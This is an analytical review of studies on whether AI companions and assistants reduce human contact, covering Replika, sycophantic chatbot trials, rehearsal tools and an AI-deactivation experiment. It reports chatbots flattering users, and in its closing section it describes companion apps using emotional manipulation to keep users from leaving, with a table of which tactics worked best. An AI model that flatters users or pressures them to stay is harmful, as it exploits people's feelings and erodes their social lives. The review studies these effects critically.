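Christoforakos and Diefenbach (2023), in *Technology as a Social Companion?*, used the same scale to study smartphones. They also describe earlier experiments by Mourey and colleagues, in which people who had just recalled being left out expected to need less contact with those close to them after interacting with a humanlike product. In their own first experiment, 159 people described either a time when a group excluded them or their own kitchen. They then rated their phones by answering questions that either treated the phone as a living thing or did not. But those who saw their phone as more humanlike were more willing to socialise. In a second experiment with 236 people,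 this link was strongest among those who readily see human qualities in objects, provided the phone's design encouraged them to do so.

These are correlations, and people who badly want company may be quicker to see their phones as humanlike. If so, a strong wish for company would go together with seeing the phone as humanlike even if the phone slightly reduced that wish.

### Two weeks with Replika

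In *Connect With Me* (Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues, 2021), 58 people chatted with Replika for at least five minutes a day for two weeks in August 2020, when the app was much less fluent than current chatbots. The researchers expected that people who felt more connected to Replika would want human company less. They found a slight link in the opposite direction (a correlation of 0.25, p = 0.057). The margin of error runs from about zero to 0.48, so a strong negative link is unlikely in this group.

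The result compares people with one another at the end of the fortnight, so it doesn't show whether any individual's wish for company had changed. Sociable people may simply warm to everyone, including chatbots. The study is also a weak test of whether a chatbot can relieve the wish for company, because the participants hardly connected with Replika. Their average connection to it was 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their daily use fell from about 19 minutes on the first day to 8 on the last.

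The team also asked participants to look up their daily time on their favourite communication app, which was WhatsApp for 50 of them. That time did not change reliably over the two weeks. But the study had no comparison group, and the figure leaves out calls on other apps and all meetings in person.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial did have a comparison group, which played word games. After one week and after two, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did. Neither study supports the idea that ten minutes a day with an AI companion satisfies the wish for human company.

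### Imagining a caring chatbot

The headline of Petrova (2026), *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, suggests much stronger evidence. The article is based on *The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, a paper by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria in *Psychology & Marketing*.

In one experiment, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and turning to a chatbot. Half read about a chatbot that answered with deep empathy, and half about one that gave generic replies. Students who imagined the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people, and their sense of closeness to the chatbot statistically accounted for both effects. In a second experiment, 350 students imagined either texting a chatbot or having it appear in their room through augmented reality, which overlays digital images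 on a view of the real world. Imagining an empathetic chatbot in the room strengthened both expectations.

The students in these experiments rated what they thought would happen, and the experiments didn't track whether anyone lost touch with a friend. Many of the students had presumably heard that chatbots isolate people. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what students believe about caring chatbots, but poor evidence of the chatbots' actual effects.

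Gupta and colleagues had started from public comments by Replika users, which at least describe real use. Some users had lost the motivation to keep up friendships because the chatbot satisfied their social needs. Some found people unpredictable by comparison and preferred the chatbot's easy attention. Another, whom Petrova (2026) quotes in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". That user may have wanted to see friends as much as ever but lacked the time.

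### When people seem harder work

The best evidence for comparison comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build both a sycophantic chatbot, which flattered users by affirming their views, and a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to agree with people anyway, the researchers added a second step to remove leftover validation from the neutral chatbot's replies. An ordinary chatbot probably falls somewhere between the two.

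Before comparing the chatbots, the team asked 228 Americans what they valued from either someone close to them or an AI. Those asked about someone close valued understanding and care much more highly (by 0.77 SD), but the two groups valued practical advice about equally. Then 391 people each discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots. The flattering one scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support (0.54 SD) and on making people feel validated (0.73 SD), but no higher on practical advice. Flattery therefore added the kind of support people usually seek from friends and family.

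In the next experiment, 592 people named the friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about a problem, discussed the problem with one of the chatbots, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make the person understand (0.18 SD), as the comparison explanation predicts. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD), which looks like relief.

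This relief is from wanting to discuss one particular problem, which is narrower than wanting company. Someone who no longer needs to talk about a row with their manager may still want to go out on Friday. But problems are one reason people ring each other, and a call about a manager often turns into a longer conversation about other things.

The team then followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to the flattering chatbot, the neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on personal topics, many about questionable decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose such decisions because careless agreement about them could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

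People who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.20 SD). A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100. Those who used the flattering chatbot were also more inclined to go to the AI for personal advice, and their preference for asking close friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.

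But they did not spend less time with others. The difference was −0.03 SD, and with about 340 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 SD either way. The trial makes a large withdrawal from friends unlikely over three weeks, but it can't exclude a small one or one that takes months to develop.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the AI with the people in their lives. The neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not by itself account for the difference.

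That analysis is weaker than it looks, because the gap is the difference between two ratings, one of them for how well friends and family understand the participant. Someone who fell out with a sister during the trial would have a narrower gap and a less satisfying social life whatever the chatbot did. Random assignment supports the conclusion that flattery lowered satisfaction, but not this explanation of how it did so.

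Another explanation is that the flattering chatbot gave worse advice. Its advice was less considerate of others than the other chatbots', and its users were more inclined to act on it. If some of them refused to help a friend because the chatbot approved of refusing, their next meeting with that friend may really have been less pleasant. The researchers tested a related idea in another 1,099 people and found that one flattering conversation did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. Three weeks of acting on bad advice could still have harmed some relationships.

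The published result also shows that a flattering AI is worse for social satisfaction than a neutral one, but it does not establish whether using a neutral one is worse than using none. People may still choose the flattering kind. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance, and they tended to say they felt it understood them best.

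Whether comparison would grow stronger with time is uncertain. Ibrahim's participants felt slightly more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, while Kirk's participants felt less understood over a month. Kirk varied how warm the AI was and Ibrahim varied how much it agreed, and the effect of agreement may fade more slowly than that of warmth.

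### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

There is less research on using AI to practice conversations, but one experiment measured what people did afterward. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, 2026), participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half chatted with an AI about something irrelevant. According to the Association for Psychological Science, those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Both groups used an AI, so the difference comes from the preparation, not from the novelty of a chatbot or a lift in mood.

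Dunn thinks rehearsal helps mainly because people work out how to begin. People who had rehearsed with the chatbot rated the real conversation about the same as those who had not, so its supportive manner did not seem to set them up for disappointment. This is a little reassuring, but only people who had the conversation could rate it. If rehearsal persuaded some very reluctant people to go ahead, their conversations may have been harder than average, and rehearsal could have helped even though the ratings were similar.

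The association's account gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit depends on AI, since a printed list of opening lines might work as well.

*AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) describes Trucey, a chatbot that coaches workers before they ask for a promotion or refuse an unreasonable request. In an experiment with 267 people, a plain handbook left participants feeling more empowered than either of two AI versions did, and they found it easier to use. This doesn't contradict Maheshka's result, since a person can feel less empowered and still approach their manager. But it does mean that when an AI coach helps more than an irrelevant chat, the benefit may come from preparing rather than from the AI.

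Workers who used Trucey in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) also found it too agreeable and asked for stricter pushback. One said that no AI could predict how a person would react if they panicked during the real conversation. Flattery therefore seems to be a problem for practice as well as for comparison, because people who rehearse with a partner who always gives way learn little about facing resistance.

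*Rehearsal* (2023) had better results with a simulation that did argue back, letting people practise a conflict through role play. In a ten-turn conflict afterwards, those who had practised were twice as likely as a comparison group to use cooperative strategies such as making a proposal, and they almost never insisted on their rights. The study measured these skills within minutes of training and did not follow people into their own quarrels. *Conversation Coach* (2026), which describes a tool that has been available to tens of thousands of managers, likewise acknowledges that it has not shown that practice improves real conversations.

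All these tools prepare people for a conversation they already have a reason to hold, but lonely people more often have no particular conversation to prepare for. Practice might still make it easier to seek one out. In interviews reported in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, a 60-year-old American said that using a chatbot had made them more comfortable speaking to a human therapist. Some Character.AI users reported something similar, but these accounts don't show how often this happens.

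### Stated wishes and actual contact

Most of the evidence concerns what people said they wanted, planned or expected.

| Study | Compared with | Stated wishes and expectations | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krämer and colleagues | An unresponsive agent | Less willing to socialise, only among people with a strong need to belong | Not measured |
| Christoforakos and colleagues | No comparison group | More connection to Replika went with slightly more wish for company | No reliable change in time on a messaging app |
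| Gupta and colleagues | An imagined chatbot with less empathy | Expected to feel less connected to others | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | A neutral chatbot | Expected more effort, and felt less need to talk further | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | A neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with social life, and keener to ask the AI for advice | No difference in time with others |
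| Maheshka and colleagues | An irrelevant AI chat | Rated the real conversation about the same | More likely to hold the conversation |

People can want company less without spending less time with others, particularly over a few weeks. Someone who doesn't feel like texting friends tonight may still go to the dinner they agreed to last month. Much contact also depends on habit, work and other people's invitations. A weaker wish for company might matter more over a year, if someone who is a little less keen each week gradually stops suggesting plans.

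The two studies that measured time spent with people or messaging them after ordinary chats with an AI found no change. This is some evidence that neither relief nor comparison is a strong cause of displacement. But both studies were short, and neither recruited people who already relied on an AI for company.

### Telling relief, comparison and practice apart

Counting meetings alone would not tell these explanations apart. Relief and comparison would both lead to fewer meetings, and practice could cancel out either effect. Suppose that, among 100 users, a chatbot leads 10 to see one fewer friend a week because they feel less need to, and gives 10 other, shy users the courage to see one more. The average number of meetings would stay the same, even though 20 people's social lives had changed.

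To tell relief, comparison and practice apart, researchers would need to ask people several times a day how much they wanted to see someone and how much effort it would take, and to record whom they contacted. If a chat relieves the wish for company, that wish should weaken and then return within hours, as hunger does, while friends seem no more or less tiring than before. A good conversation with a stranger should have the same effect. If people compare their friends with the AI, friends should seem more tiring, including on days without a chat, and this should happen with a flattering chatbot but not with one that argues. If chatting is practice for talking to people, approaching them should seem to take less effort, and users should start more conversations themselves.

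Taking the chatbot away would be a second test. If it had weakened the wish for company by relieving loneliness, that wish should recover within a day or so. If it had made friends seem worse by comparison, the effect might take weeks to fade, as people get used to ordinary friends again. Any benefits from practising conversation should last. A trial could randomly assign people to two months with a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, one for rehearsing real conversations, or no AI, then follow them for another month without AI.

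## Can using AI for ordinary tasks reduce human contact?

Most people use AI assistants for help with tasks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77% of use, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

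Using AI for tasks could still reduce contact with people by removing reasons to call them. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, instead of ringing their father, doesn't hear that their sister has a new job. This can happen even though the exchange takes only a minute and doesn't relieve loneliness.

### Why people ask the assistant first

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the "help-seeker's dilemma" at work. People who ask a colleague for help admit that they can't manage alone, risk looking less competent and may feel they owe a favour. They avoid all of this by asking a chatbot privately.

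For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities. One said that with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite". Another found help from friends more comforting, but no longer thought it worth the trouble of asking. Thirteen said that asking people for help now often led back to AI, because friends passed on ChatGPT's answer or told them to ask it themselves. This happened even to a student who had never used AI. A sample of 17 volunteers can't establish how common this change is, but the interviews show how one person's use of AI can affect another's contact with people.

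Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude. The same person was also asking far more questions than before, so the number going to colleagues need not have fallen by 80% to 90%. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 40 in total, with 85% going to Claude, still asks colleagues six.

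About half of the staff reported no change in how they worked with their team. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. Staff didn't respond anonymously, so they may have played down their complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found working mostly with AI agents could become lonely, so the company introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches.

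In an experiment on help-seeking, Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine ten situations in which they had a presentation due that day and a colleague they could ask. In eight situations they had already used AI for the task, and in two they had worked without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they were 0.24 points less willing to seek and use the colleague's feedback when they had used AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and smaller for feedback on a draft (0.26). The differences for finding information and for reassurance were not statistically significant.

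Participants were 0.31 points less willing to ask a colleague after using AI privately than after using it in a workspace that colleagues could see. Since about half of the AI situations were of each kind, the results imply that private use lowered willingness by about 0.39 points compared with working without AI, and visible use by about 0.09. Participants said that a colleague who could see the AI conversation already knew the background and could tell that they had tried.

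Participants reported their intentions toward an imaginary colleague, and everyone saw situations with and without AI, so many could have guessed the purpose. The researchers also recruited only people who used AI at work several times a week and did not distrust it. The experiment makes it plausible that AI reduces requests for help, but it doesn't show how many fewer conversations people would have in a real office.

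### What small exchanges are worth

When people ask AI everyday questions instead of asking each other, the lost contact matters only if such brief, practical exchanges do them some good. Research suggests that pleasant encounters with strangers help somewhat to meet the need to belong, although Baumeister and Leary had earlier thought that a series of them could not satisfy it.

The most relevant experiment, Sandstrom and Dunn's *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (2014), compared customers who smiled, made eye contact and chatted briefly with a barista with customers who were as efficient as possible. Those who chatted were in a better mood afterwards, and a greater feeling of belonging seemed to explain part of the difference. Both groups got their coffee, so the comparison isolates the effect of the social contact that efficiency removes. An AI assistant similarly supplies an answer without a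 conversation with another person.

The same two psychologists found in *Social Interactions and Well-Being* (2014) that students felt happier and had a stronger sense of belonging on days when they interacted with more classmates than usual. Michigan Public (2023) describes how they extended this to all daily contact by having more than 50 people carry two clickers for six days, one to count conversations with people close to them and the other to count those with acquaintances and strangers. Contact with acquaintances was again linked to well-being. But the effect may also run the other way, with people talking to more people when they already feel cheerful.

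Even a greeting may improve well-being. In *Minimal social interactions and life satisfaction*, Aşçıgil, Günaydın and colleagues (2025) studied a representative sample of 3,266 people in Turkey and a mostly British sample of 60,141. In Turkey, people who more often greeted, thanked or talked to acquaintances were more satisfied with their lives. In both samples, people who talked to strangers more often were also more satisfied. *Minimal social interactions with strangers predict greater subjective well-being* reports that, among 856 commuters, those who greeted or thanked their shuttle drivers had greater well-being.

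To test whether these exchanges raise life satisfaction or the reverse, Aşçıgil's team used an instrumental variable, a third factor that should affect satisfaction only by changing how often people have the exchanges. The analysis suggested that the exchanges do raise satisfaction, but this result depends on that assumption, which the data can't prove. Dolan (2023), in *New study highlights the psychological power of minimal social interactions*, also points out that participants reported their own contacts and that the team didn't measure the quality of their close relationships. People with happy home lives may be both more satisfied and friendlier to bus drivers, which could explain the link.

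This research mostly measured mood and life satisfaction, so it doesn't show that losing small exchanges makes people lonelier. Asking a colleague for help is also more awkward than thanking a barista, but it is more likely to lead to the lasting bond that Baumeister and Leary described, because the two colleagues will meet again.

### Where the saved time goes

An assistant could also increase contact with people by saving users time. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 31% of workers who had used AI at work that week thought it had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter thought it had saved less than an hour. One to two hours a week is 9 to 17 minutes a day, or a quarter to a half of the 35 minutes the average American spends socializing each day.

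There is little sign that people spend this time with friends. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. To separate ChatGPT's effects from those of, say, a new job, they predicted who would adopt it from each household's browsing in 2021, before its release. Adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing, which includes Instagram and the sports site ESPN, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Time on productive tasks, including time on ChatGPT itself, did not change.

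Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT frees time for leisure by making productive tasks more efficient. But if leisure browsing rose and productive browsing stayed the same, people spent more time on their home computers overall. That extra time must have come from something the records don't cover, such as phones, television, work, sleep or time with other people. The estimated rise is also so large, at about four and a half times the previous amount of leisure browsing, that its exact size deserves little trust.

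Time diaries suggest that time saved by using AI may go to work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) ranked occupations by how closely their tasks match AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly work hours in an occupation three-quarters of the way up this ranking increased by about 3.75 relative to those in an occupation a quarter of the way up. People in the more exposed occupations also had less leisure away from screens, including socializing. But the diaries end in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and don't record whether anyone used AI. Office jobs, which tend to be more exposed to AI, were also still adjusting to the end of the pandemic.

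### Two weeks without an assistant

In the most direct test, Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from people who already used them. One of the researchers, Robert Kraut, led the 1998 study *Internet paradox*. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Of these, 84.4% used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes.

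A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days for 306 randomly chosen people and for one day for the other 319. Everyone answered one survey beforehand and four more during the two weeks, and filled in short daily questionnaires about whom they had seen and what they had done. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
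|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily number of social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the block ended | −0.16 | 0.016 |

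Loneliness fell during the block by the equivalent of about one point on the UCLA scale. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. People also worked about as long as before, so the extra contact did not replace working time.

At the end, the two-week group described how their social lives had changed. They reported an improvement in about 42% of the answers, little or no change in another 42%, and a mixed or worse experience in 9%. In 18.8%, they said they had sought more interaction, for example by staying longer in conversations. Others mentioned more free time and fewer distractions (9.2%) or being more present with people (8.5%).

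Only 7.7% of the answers, from about 20 people, explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. If these people alone had produced the average fall in loneliness, each would have had to become less lonely by an implausible 1.3 SD or so. Either many people asked others for help without noticing the change, or the block reduced loneliness mainly in other ways.

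Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness was explained by people's social lives after the first week. The indirect effect was −0.025 SD through time spent socializing and −0.054 SD through satisfaction with social interactions, or roughly a quarter and a half of the total fall of about 0.10 SD. These estimates come from separate models and probably overlap, so they can't be added together. The estimate for time spent socializing is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from −0.057 to −0.001. The links between people's social lives and their loneliness are also only correlations, since a good week could both bring people together and make them feel less lonely.

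When people lost access to ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had been using it for longer, but not among those who used it for more minutes a day. If ChatGPT reduced human contact by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most company when they lost it. The result fits better with people slowly losing the habit of asking others. But heavy users presumably ask ChatGPT more questions, so they should also have gained more if the cause was asking ChatGPT instead of people. The researchers could not randomly assign how long people had used ChatGPT, and early users may differ from later ones in their jobs or friendships.

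### How far to trust the result

The team chose a sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the fall in loneliness they found. Because they surveyed each person several times, the experiment was more precise than that sample size alone would suggest. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, so the data are compatible with a fall in loneliness of between 0.01 and 0.19 SD.

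Loneliness was also one of three main outcomes, and the other two did not change. The researchers had predicted that loneliness would fall, so they did not adjust its p-value for the number of tests. Multiplying that p-value by three, the simplest adjustment, gives 0.084, which is no longer significant.

A fifth of the participants dropped out before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group. The bonus for complying was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day, which probably explains the gap. The uneven dropout could bias the result if loneliness was falling more among people who left the one-day group than among those who stayed. It would explain the whole effect only if the extra people who left had improved by about 0.7 SD more than those who stayed, which is unlikely. A difference of 0.2 SD would explain about a quarter of the effect. The researchers' correction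 for dropout gave similar estimates.

In the two-week group, 81% of those who finished kept to the AI block. The analysis also included those who broke it, so actually giving up AI could have a somewhat larger effect. The extension detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the team relied on what participants reported about using other assistants on their phones.

As in the social media trials, expectations could have affected people's answers. Someone who believes that chatbots isolate people may notice and remember more conversations with people during two weeks without a chatbot. The comparison group's one-day block can't create the same expectations as a two-week block. The lack of change in mood is mildly reassuring, since people who simply wanted to report a benefit would probably have said they felt happier too.

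According to the paper's abstract, the block significantly increased time spent socializing, but the average increase over the two weeks was not significant. The gap between the groups did grow significantly, by 0.024 SD a day. At that rate, it would have gone from about zero at the start to about 0.3 SD by the end. This could be because people need time to arrange to see others, in which case two weeks would be too short to show the full effect.

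The main statistical model also differed from the one the team registered before the experiment. The team had planned to compare loneliness at the start and end, adjusting for each person's first score. The published model instead uses all the surveys and adjusts for personal characteristics. The team says the planned kind of comparison, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction, but that doesn't establish that they were statistically significant.

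The lasting fall in loneliness is harder to explain. The follow-up estimate is larger, but it comes from 442 people and a different model, so it doesn't show that the effect grew. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. People might have kept up renewed contact with friends without continuing to use AI less, but the follow-up did not measure contact.

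OpenAI partly funded the study with a research grant. The researchers say the company had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not reflect well on its product.

### What a replication would need

A replication with the same design would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, and about 4,000 if the true effect is 0.05 SD. The researchers should commit to a statistical model in advance and pay both groups enough that they finish the surveys. Asking the comparison group to give up something else for two weeks, such as news sites, would make the two groups' expectations more alike.

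The replication should also measure contact without relying on participants' memory. Participants could wear the kind of recorder that Pfeifer and Mehl used to count spoken words, or a friend or colleague could separately report how often the two of them talked. To test whether AI reduces contact by answering questions people would otherwise ask each other, participants could note each time they would have asked an AI, and whether they searched the web, asked someone or gave up instead.

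Some teams or groups of friends should also give up AI together. If only one person does, the colleague they turn to may just paste in ChatGPT's answer, as the friends of Hou's student did.

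## What if the alternative to an AI companion is no company at all?

A chatbot can only displace company its user would otherwise have had. Zhang and colleagues found that intensive users of Character.AI spent less time with people in person, but some may have had nobody to see. For them, an evening with a chatbot replaces an evening alone, so it hardly matters that texting a fellow student would have worked better.

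This objection weakens over longer periods. If a widower with nobody to talk to starts using a chatbot in March, it doesn't replace any company at first. But without it, he might have joined a choir by September because he could no longer stand the quiet. The chatbot's effect on isolated people therefore depends partly on whether they would eventually have found company, which surveys can't measure.

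### Do isolated people gain more, or well-connected ones?

In 2001, Kiesler and colleagues described two opposing predictions about who would benefit from the internet. Under the "rich get richer" hypothesis, sociable people with plenty of support gain most, because they use the internet to reach out and have the skills to get a warm response. Under the "social compensation" hypothesis, introverts and people with little support gain most, because they can find online what they lack nearby, while people with good relationships may lose out if they replace strong ties with weaker ones.

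Their own data suggested that the internet did more for people who were already sociable. In their second sample, the computer and television buyers, extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. The evidence about social support was weaker, because it made a significant difference only to family communication and computer skills. The team had planned an experiment in which half of the computer buyers got free internet access, but 84% of the other half got online on their own within six months. The study therefore became an ordinary survey, and other differences between heavy and light users could explain the results.

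A later meta-analysis, *Do the Socially Rich Get Richer?* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), combined 178 samples, totaling 108,068 participants, to examine who uses social network sites most and who benefits from them. Socially anxious adults used the sites more than other adults, as social compensation predicts, but they had no more support or useful contacts online. Lonely people had fewer of these contacts. Extraverts used the sites more and also had more of these contacts. People can therefore turn to a technology to make up for missing company and still not find any.

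The effects also vary widely between people. Pouwels, Valkenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Some socially poor but also some socially rich adolescents feel closer*, asked 383 Dutch teenagers six times a day for three weeks whether they had just used social media with friends and how close they felt to them. About 25% of those who were lonely or had little support from friends felt closer afterwards, compared with 12% of those who were well supported or not lonely, so each hypothesis held for a minority. But only 1% to 6% of the teenagers both felt closer after using social media and grew closer to their friends over the following three months.

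The rich-get-richer hypothesis should apply less to AI companions, because extraverts benefit from the internet by reaching other people, and a companion app doesn't introduce them to anyone. Social compensation looks more plausible for chatbots than it did for social media, because a chatbot always replies, while an anxious person who posts online still needs other people to respond. Evidence from Character.AI users only partly fits this hypothesis. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that people with few confidants were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, but single people were slightly less likely to do so than people with partners.

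### Older people who live alone

The most encouraging figures come from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. On a three-item loneliness scale (range 3 to 9), those who used AI for company scored 1.6 points lower than non-users among people with relatively few human ties, and 0.7 points lower among people with relatively many. Social compensation predicts this larger difference among people with fewer ties.

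But chatting seems unlikely to have caused the whole 1.6-point gap, which is more than a quarter of the scale's range, because trials with the general public have found lasting effects close to zero. The survey questioned people only once and did not sample them at random, and older people who take up a chatbot may be more curious or less withdrawn than their neighbours in ways that the adjustments for health, household and digital circumstances missed. Among the 168 users, those who depended on the AI emotionally, for example by becoming upset when it was unavailable, were lonelier.

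Before-and-after studies also look promising. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of talking robots, voice assistants and chatbots, ten of which recruited only older people living alone. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations in the ten studies with usable figures. Too few studies had a suitable comparison group, so the review could not subtract the change that occurred in people without a device. People often volunteer for such studies when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway, and a researcher's visit to install a robot may itself reduce loneliness.

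Only one of the 17 studies used a language model, and it lacked the figures needed for the average. The average of 0.35 comes entirely from older technology, such as Amazon's Echo speaker. None of the studies used a validated measure of social isolation, so they can't show whether people with a device saw more or fewer visitors.

Randomised trials are scarcer. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three of them, with 190 participants in total. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or serious harm. A two-month study in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* did measure isolation. Among 60 older adults living alone, the 30 with an AI care robot improved more than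 the other 30 in loneliness, isolation and depression. This is some evidence that AI company doesn't replace time with people in the group that matters most here, but only 30 people had the robot.

### Why people choose a chatbot over a person

*Social Snacks* (Ye, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, describes interviews with people who use chatbots for emotional support. Some could not afford therapy or needed someone to talk to in the middle of the night. Others feared judgement, did not want to burden their friends, or valued the privacy. Stigma, disability, trauma and relationships that felt unsafe also kept people from confiding in those around them. One man, Trevor, used a $20 ChatGPT subscription to create an AI girlfriend, whom he called a "diet girlfriend". He did not think AI could replace people, but thought it could make life easier for those who can't find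 a partner.

Ye argues that for many users the alternative is isolation, but the reasons people gave support this to different degrees. A chatbot isn't replacing a therapist for someone who can't afford one, and at three in the morning even someone with many friends may have nobody to call. But someone who uses a chatbot for fear of burdening friends does have friends, and if they would have welcomed a call, the chatbot has displaced it. People also tend to expect calls to be more awkward than they are, so users may be wrong when they believe nobody is available.

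*Digital Companionship (2025)*, a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that people saw chatbots as filling gaps in their relationships rather than replacing them. A 43-year-old man worn out by keeping up appearances after a divorce liked that he didn't need a social mask with the AI. The Replika user Sara Megan Kay, who spent years trying to get what she needed from the people in her life, told Axios that users like her are "lonely, not stupid". These accounts are good evidence of why people start using AI companions but weaker evidence of the effects, since people in the Replika trial who said the app had helped their social lives did not score better on measures of social health.

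Some autistic people use AI to make contact with others easier. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) describes users who ask ChatGPT to explain what a colleague's message implies, or to give their own messages the tone that non-autistic readers expect. Here the AI translates between two people, which is closer to stimulating human contact than to displacing it. Some users in the same study felt at home with ChatGPT because its literal, logical manner resembled their own. They might also come to find it easier to talk to than people.

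The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn takes a middle position. "If you're starving and what you have available is some chips, eat them," she told the Association for Psychological Science. She sees nothing terrible in turning to a chatbot when deprived of company, provided it does not replace better kinds of company. This is sensible advice, but not a research finding. Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be more vulnerable to further isolation. The food comparison also assumes that people who turn to a chatbot will still want human company enough to look for it. Ten minutes a day with Replika did not weaken people's wish for company, but those people were not deprived of it.

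### What apps do when users say goodbye

Whether an AI companion leaves room for other people also depends on how its company designed it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

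Researchers found pressure to stay in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found none from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and which they had chosen because they expected this result. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them, but a single app can't show whether its purpose or its business model explains the difference.

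To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies modelled on those in the audit, and people could then stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

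| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat (seconds) | Extra messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
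| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest without putting them off the app, so a company that wants longer sessions has a reason to prefer it. People stayed out of curiosity and did not enjoy the chat more. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on attachment.

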